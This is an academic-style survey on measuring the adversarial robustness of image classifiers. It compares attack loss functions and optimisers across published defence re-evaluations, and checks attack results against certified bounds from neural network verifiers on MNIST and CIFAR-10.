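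The first attack on k-winners-take-all ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The cross-entropy fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The second attack estimated the slope of the loss over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this type more than 40%, so adding the defence had made the network less robust.

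Tramèr and colleagues say they estimate the slope from finite differences, which requires only values of the loss, but the formula they print averages gradients. The distinction matters because gradients taken between the jumps leave out the jumps themselves. Either way, the loss was still cross-entropy. The attack succeeded because it estimated the slope better, using two million evaluations per image.

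### Defences with random predictions

Cross-entropy was stronger than untargeted DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences. They attribute this to cross-entropy continuing to lower the true class's probability after the first success, so that the error recurs on more runs. For example, if the randomness adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to the wrong class's margin over the true class, a point with an average margin of 0.1 is misclassified 54% of the time, and one with an average margin of 2 is misclassified 98% of the time.

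Untargeted DLR is constant wherever the true class ranks third, however small the gaps between the logits, so the attack has no gradient to follow there. FAB looks for adversarial examples at the decision boundary, so a small random variation can undo them. Croce and Hein left FAB out of three of the nine tests, and in the other six it was far weaker than either loss.

The gap between cross-entropy and DLR was widest on JEM-0, a classifier by Grathwohl and co-authors with a published robust accuracy of 19.8%. Its robust accuracy was 7.19% under the cross-entropy attack and 12.63% under the DLR attack.

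However, randomness has little influence on JEM-0, so it probably does not explain this gap. Croce and Hein also reused the adversarial examples from JEM-0 on JEM-10, a more random version. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on the cross-entropy examples and by 3.3 on the DLR examples. If cross-entropy led because its examples withstand randomness better, accuracy should have risen less on them than on the DLR examples. Cross-entropy probably just finds more adversarial examples on these networks.

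How an attack handles a defence's randomness can matter much more than its loss. ME-Net, a defence by Yang and co-authors, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues ran the inventors' attack, which computes gradients as if this processing left the image unchanged, and measured 35% accuracy on an ordinary ME-Net network and 50% on an adversarially trained one. Averaging 40 gradients at each attack step, each with a new random choice of pixels, lowered accuracy to 15% and 32%. In Croce and Hein's tests of ME-Net, changing the loss from DLR to cross-entropy lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

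### A missing sign

In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss was largest for Hu and co-authors' detector of adversarial images. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack takes too many steps to change the prediction. A successful adversarial example must therefore be stable under noise but close to a decision boundary.

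Hu and co-authors attacked their own defence with PGD at ε = 0.1. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspicious because success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few points at most. They looked at the code and found that the attack multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign.

When an attack doesn't take the sign of the gradient, the gradient's length determines how far the attack moves. The cross-entropy gradient often has a length of $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, but its length can be as large as 1 when the two leading classes are almost tied. With a step size of 1, a thousand steps at a gradient length of $10^{-5}$ move the image by at most 0.01 in L2. The length of the margin gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten, so the margin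 attack kept moving where the cross-entropy attack nearly stopped.

The explanation agrees with the cross-entropy gradient, which contains the factor $1 - p_y$. But Tramèr and colleagues do not report the success of the two losses with the sign restored, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain. Hu and co-authors told them that they had left out the sign intentionally. The detector counts how many of the same unsigned steps an image needs, so the count is a poor measure of distance to the boundary.

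The attack that broke the defence goes as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to find a point that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.
2. Search the line between this point and the original image by repeated halving. If the current point is too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is unstable under noise, move back.
3. Stop at a point that passes both checks. If a point fails both, start again from a new adversarial example.

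This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial images. The margin loss had given a more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness than cross-entropy, but both estimates were far too high.

### When the loss itself was wrong

In another defence, Yin and co-authors trained one detector per class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score, rejecting images on which every score was low. Their attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes but ignored the true class's score, so the loss could rise without bringing the attack any closer to success.

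Suppose the true class scores 3 and the leading rival scores 1. If a perturbation raises both scores by 2, the attack's loss, which is the rival's score, rises from 1 to 3, but the prediction stays the same. An attack can therefore increase this loss without causing a misclassification (an objective failure).

Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised its score minus the highest other score:

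$$L_t = h_t - \max_{i \ne t} h_i$$

Once the target class led by a small amount, they raised its score further so that the defence would not reject the image. They repeated this for every wrong class, with 100 steps each. With the defence set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The extra runs may account for some of the drop, but doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the loss function is the more likely cause.

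An attack can succeed even when its loss does not always agree with the defence's prediction. EMPIR, a defence by Sen and co-authors, takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the cross-entropy of the three networks' average probabilities. They knew that this loss need not agree with the vote, but the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

Rounding was part of the problem in a defence by Verma and Swami, who combined several networks using error-correcting codes. They reported 57% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single class, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

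The code passed the networks' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed some of these operations and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which brought accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also used nine target classes with five starts for each and counted successes at any step of the attack. They do not give separate results for the simpler code and the new loss.

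Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether large logits explained the apparent robustness of the defence by Pang and co-authors that replaces the training loss. The largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, as in attacks on defensive distillation, lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then used a loss that measures how far the network's internal features are from those of a target class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%, so the scale of the logits was only part of the problem.

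### What a re-test leaves open

An ensemble defence by Pang and co-authors shows how far accuracy can fall when the attack's loss stays the same. They had claimed 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 against an attack that took ten steps of ε/10. Steps of that size take a pixel from the centre of the ball to its edge only if all ten move it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

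| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Inventors' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |

A different attack then reduced accuracy to 0%. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. If someone had switched to the margin loss while making the other changes, the whole drop might have looked like an effect of the loss.

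The networks tested can also differ from the published ones. Croce and Hein had to retrain three of their 49 networks from the original code, including the MNIST network with the largest drop, 64 points. Some published figures came from only part of the test set.

The re-tests do not show what share of all defences would fail. Croce and Hein could test only networks they could obtain or retrain, and several researchers did not answer their requests. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas.

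AutoAttack's results are not final either. Its evaluation covers four of the thirteen defences in the other study. On two of these, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors. On the adversarially trained ME-Net, however, it reduced accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the hand-designed attack, though the two teams may have tested different versions of the defence.

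### Current reporting practice

RobustBench's maintainers now test models with a common procedure, the standard AutoAttack, using all four attacks and 100 steps for each gradient-based run. They exclude models that have mostly zero gradients, make randomised predictions or run an optimisation loop during classification. These rules keep out ME-Net and the detector by Hu and co-authors, for which AutoAttack's figures would be hard to trust.

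Papers on new defences now commonly include AutoAttack, as the 2026 papers on *CARD* and on activation scaling do, but some shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a final layer that assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest in the network's feature space. To save computation, Wang left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting figures are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

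Wang argues that the comparison is still fair because the original and modified networks face the same attack. This is true only if the shortened attack misses about as many adversarial examples on both networks. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the new layer can make the predictions jump when the image changes slightly. To deal with the jumps, Wang also attacks smoother versions of the network and tests the resulting images on the real one.

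Leaving out FAB is probably harmless when testing ordinary adversarially trained networks. But in Croce and Hein's evaluation, FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, all with unusual defences. Leaving it out is therefore riskiest when testing a new defence.

The smallest gain Wang reports is 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, or about ten of the 2,500 test images. At an accuracy near 43%, the standard error of each figure is about one point. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but a gain of ten images is still weak evidence.

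For others to interpret a robust accuracy, the evaluation has to state more than the name of the attack.

| What to state | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The norm, ε and the range of pixel values | They define the ball, and figures from different balls are not comparable. |
| The network, and the number and choice of test images | Retraining can change the network, and a small sample adds error. |
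| The loss, and whether the attack is targeted | On a network by Kim and Wang, untargeted DLR left 48.41% and targeted DLR 35.93%. |
| The step rule, step size, iterations and restarts | PGD with and without the sign are different attacks. |
| The treatment of randomness | The result depends on how many gradients the attack averages and how many predictions the evaluation uses. |
| The rule for counting successes | An attack may count any adversarial point along its path or only the last one. |
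| The rule for combining attacks | On a network by Wang and Zhang, the best single attack left 29.10%, but counting an image as broken if any attack succeeded left 26.93%. |

The last rule also affects Wang's figures, because the protocol takes the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which can be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack's image-by-image rule.

The class centres in Wang's defence depend partly on the other images in the same batch, so an image's prediction can change from one batch to another. Anyone evaluating it therefore also has to state which images share a batch and whether the attacker may change all of them.

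## Checking attacks against proved bounds

Re-testing with a stronger attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, but it cannot show how far that bound still is from the true value. A verifier tries to prove, for each test image, that the classifier is right at every point in the perturbation ball. The share of images with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Running an attack and a verifier on the same network and ball therefore bounds the true value on both sides and limits how much the attack can have missed.

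### How a proof works

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes verification as finding the smallest lead that the true class's logit has over any other class's logit anywhere in the ball. If that lead is positive, the network is robust at that image. The lead is the margin loss with its sign reversed, so while an attacker can choose a surrogate loss, the verifier has to show that the largest margin loss in the ball is negative.

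Computing the largest margin exactly can take too long, so many verifiers compute an upper bound on it instead. If the bound is negative, the image is proved robust. If it is positive, the image remains undecided, because the bound may be loose.

For example, suppose that one input value x may vary between −1 and 1 and that the margin is

$$m = \max(x, 0) - 2\max(x - 0.5,\, 0) - 0.6$$

Each max(·, 0) is a ReLU, a common network unit that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise. The largest margin is −0.1, at x = 0.5, so the classifier is right everywhere. Three methods differ in whether they can prove it:

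1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. The first unit is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so m is at most 0.4. This is too loose, because the two units never take those values at the same x.
2. A linear relaxation keeps track of x. It replaces the first unit with the straight line (x + 1)/2, which is never below it in this range. The bound falls to 0.15, which is still positive.
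3. Branch and bound splits the range at x = 0. To the left, both units are 0 and m is −0.6. To the right, the first unit equals x, and the relaxation gives −0.1. Both bounds are negative, so the proof is complete.

Mixed-integer programming makes the same splits by means of variables that can only be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write a ReLU with input v and output y as

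$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge v, \quad y \le ua, \quad y \le v - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

where l and u are limits on v. If a is 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and if a is 1, they force y to equal v. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation again. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball needs no such variable. In the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, this left on average about 1,900 of the 107,496 ReLUs to resolve for each image.

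Interval arithmetic and relaxations alone are incomplete, so they leave some robust images without a proof. Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound can be complete, meaning that with enough time they return either a proof or an adversarial example for every image. Their worst-case running time grows exponentially, so researchers set a time limit and count the images left undecided.

### A bracket on MNIST

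Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network by Zhang and co-authors in the L∞ ball with ε = 0.3. The network's robust accuracy has a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 test images.

The network classifies 98.38% of the unperturbed images correctly. Between 442 and 506 of those images therefore have an adversarial example in the ball. The table shows how many each attack found.

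| Attack | Robust accuracy | Overstated by, in points | Images broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, APGD | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 | 306 |
| Targeted DLR, APGD | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 | 350 |
| FAB | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 | 154 |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 | 441 |
| All four together | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 | 442 |

The robust accuracy that Zhang and co-authors published, 96.38%, was 2.42 to 3.06 points too high.

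Replacing cross-entropy with targeted DLR lowers accuracy by 0.44 points, but targeted DLR also ran up to nine times per image, and cross-entropy only once. Targeted DLR still missed at least 92 images that another attack broke. These must be search failures, because the nine targets cover every wrong class on MNIST and the targeted DLR loss is positive only where the classifier is wrong. The 136 or more images that cross-entropy missed could also include objective failures.

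Square Attack broke all but one of the images that the four attacks combined broke. On this network, how an attack searches evidently matters more than whether it uses cross-entropy or DLR.

### Exact answers on small networks

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier to completion on several MNIST networks, so they could compare PGD with the exact robust accuracy. The four networks in the table have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but each was trained separately for its stated ε. The last column shows how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example, as a share of the correctly classified images that have one in the ball.

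| ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. The networks also differ between rows, so the trend down the table is not an effect of ε alone.

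The verifier also nearly determined the exact robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, reaching its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. The true robust accuracy is between 22.40% and 22.71%, and the PGD estimate was 23.48%. That estimate is only about one point too high, but the network classifies only 27% of unperturbed images correctly, so any attack could break only a few images. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the images it could have broken.

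PGD usually succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply when that example was almost at distance ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer starting points leading to an adversarial example, which would be a search failure. A failure of the objective could produce the same pattern. If the nearest adversarial example is only just inside the ball, the largest margin in the ball is probably small, and cross-entropy can peak at a correctly classified point only when that margin is small.

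They also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that as many of its nearest adversarial examples as possible lie at a distance just below ε. The network would look robust under PGD even though it isn't.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much closer an adversarial example could be than the one an attack found, rather than counting the images where the attack missed one. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier, on a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and on an adversarially trained version of it. For ten images and nine target classes each, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner margin attack. They then used Reluplex to check repeatedly whether a closer adversarial example existed, halving the range of possible distances each time until it was below 0.001.

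On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases under the L∞ norm. The attack's adversarial examples were 0.042 from the original image on average, and the closest possible ones averaged 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the average distances were 0.211 for the attack's examples and 0.193 for the closest possible ones. On both networks, the closest possible example was on average about 11.6% nearer than the attack's, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% nearer.

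Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to local minima. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the closest adversarial example, gradient descent found that example, but small random moves did not help much. The margin loss was therefore adequate in these cases, and the search had initially gone in the wrong direction.

"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" concludes that iterative attacks are nearly optimal. That is reasonable for comparing two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the exact minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances give 4.3, because the attack overstated the distance by a similar proportion on each network. A 12% error in distance can matter much more for robust accuracy at a fixed ε if many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the ball.

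Tjeng and colleagues ran one form of PGD, and Carlini and colleagues ran one margin attack, so neither study varied the loss. Their results show how much an attack can miss, but not how cross-entropy, margin and DLR rank against the exact answer.

One could run all three losses with the same optimiser on images for which a verifier has found an adversarial example. If an attack fails, comparing the cross-entropy at the verifier's example with its value where the attack ended would help explain why. A higher value at the verifier's example means the search missed a better point, while a lower value makes objective failure a plausible but unproven explanation.

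### What verifiers can decide in 2026

Verifiers now handle much larger networks than in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual competition, which included CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters and allowed 100 seconds per image. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Many of the tasks concern small controllers or other systems with few inputs, so this success rate does not apply to image classifiers in general.

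The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. One set of tasks uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of those tasks only a single pixel can change. Another set uses vision transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the perturbation ball has radius ε = 1/255.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column shows the highest possible robust accuracy, which counts both proved and undecided images as robust.

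| ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

The narrower bracket in the larger ball is surprising, but the training helps explain it. All four networks come from certified training, which lowers an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. Melis and colleagues say that current methods combine a bound from interval arithmetic with ordinary adversarial training. The networks for 8/255 probably lost more flexibility to make the proofs possible, since they classify only about 57% of unperturbed images correctly.

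On other networks of this kind, accuracy under attack is close to certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, named after their training methods. The IBP network had 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy. The corresponding figures were 34.8% and 34.6% for TAPS, and 35.7% and 35.3% for SABR, so no other loss or optimiser could lower any of the three attack figures by more than 0.4 points.

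Some networks are designed to make proof easier by limiting how fast the logits can change with the input (a Lipschitz bound). A large enough lead for the top logit at the original image then proves that no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), such methods have been the undisputed leaders in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their proofs also hold only for a specific ball. BRONet-L, one such network, has a certified accuracy of 42.5% in the L2 ball of radius 108/255 (about 0.42), but an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%.

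The networks with the highest robust accuracy under attack are hard to check against proved bounds. In the comparison by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, the larger CIFAR-10 network had 70.73% accuracy after targeted DLR at 8/255, about twice the best certified figure in the table above. The two figures come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify, and without a useful lower bound nobody can tell how far a figure like 70.73% overstates the true robust accuracy.

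A proof, unlike an adversarial example, requires trust in the tool that produced it. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. One set of tasks contains counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, to expose tools that wrongly claim a proof.

Rounding errors limit both attacks and proved bounds. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the decision boundary may change class depending on the software that runs the network. The 2026 rules therefore allow a small tolerance in a counterexample's output but none in its input, because accepting points slightly outside the ball would change the threat model.

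### Why the ranking of losses may not carry over

The training method affects how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1. The verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on the network with certified training and decided every image. On the adversarially trained network, it averaged 136 seconds and left 3% of images undecided. It also had to resolve an average of 546 ReLUs per image on that network, compared with 121 on the other.

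The images and networks that verifiers can decide are an unusual sample. Most of the defences on which cross-entropy, margin and DLR attacks differ by ten points or more have no proved bound. On certified CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and the proved bound may be too small for the losses to differ much.

The choice of attack may not carry over either. The MNIST bracket supports using Square Attack, but relying on it alone for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and co-authors would overstate that network's robustness by at least nine points.
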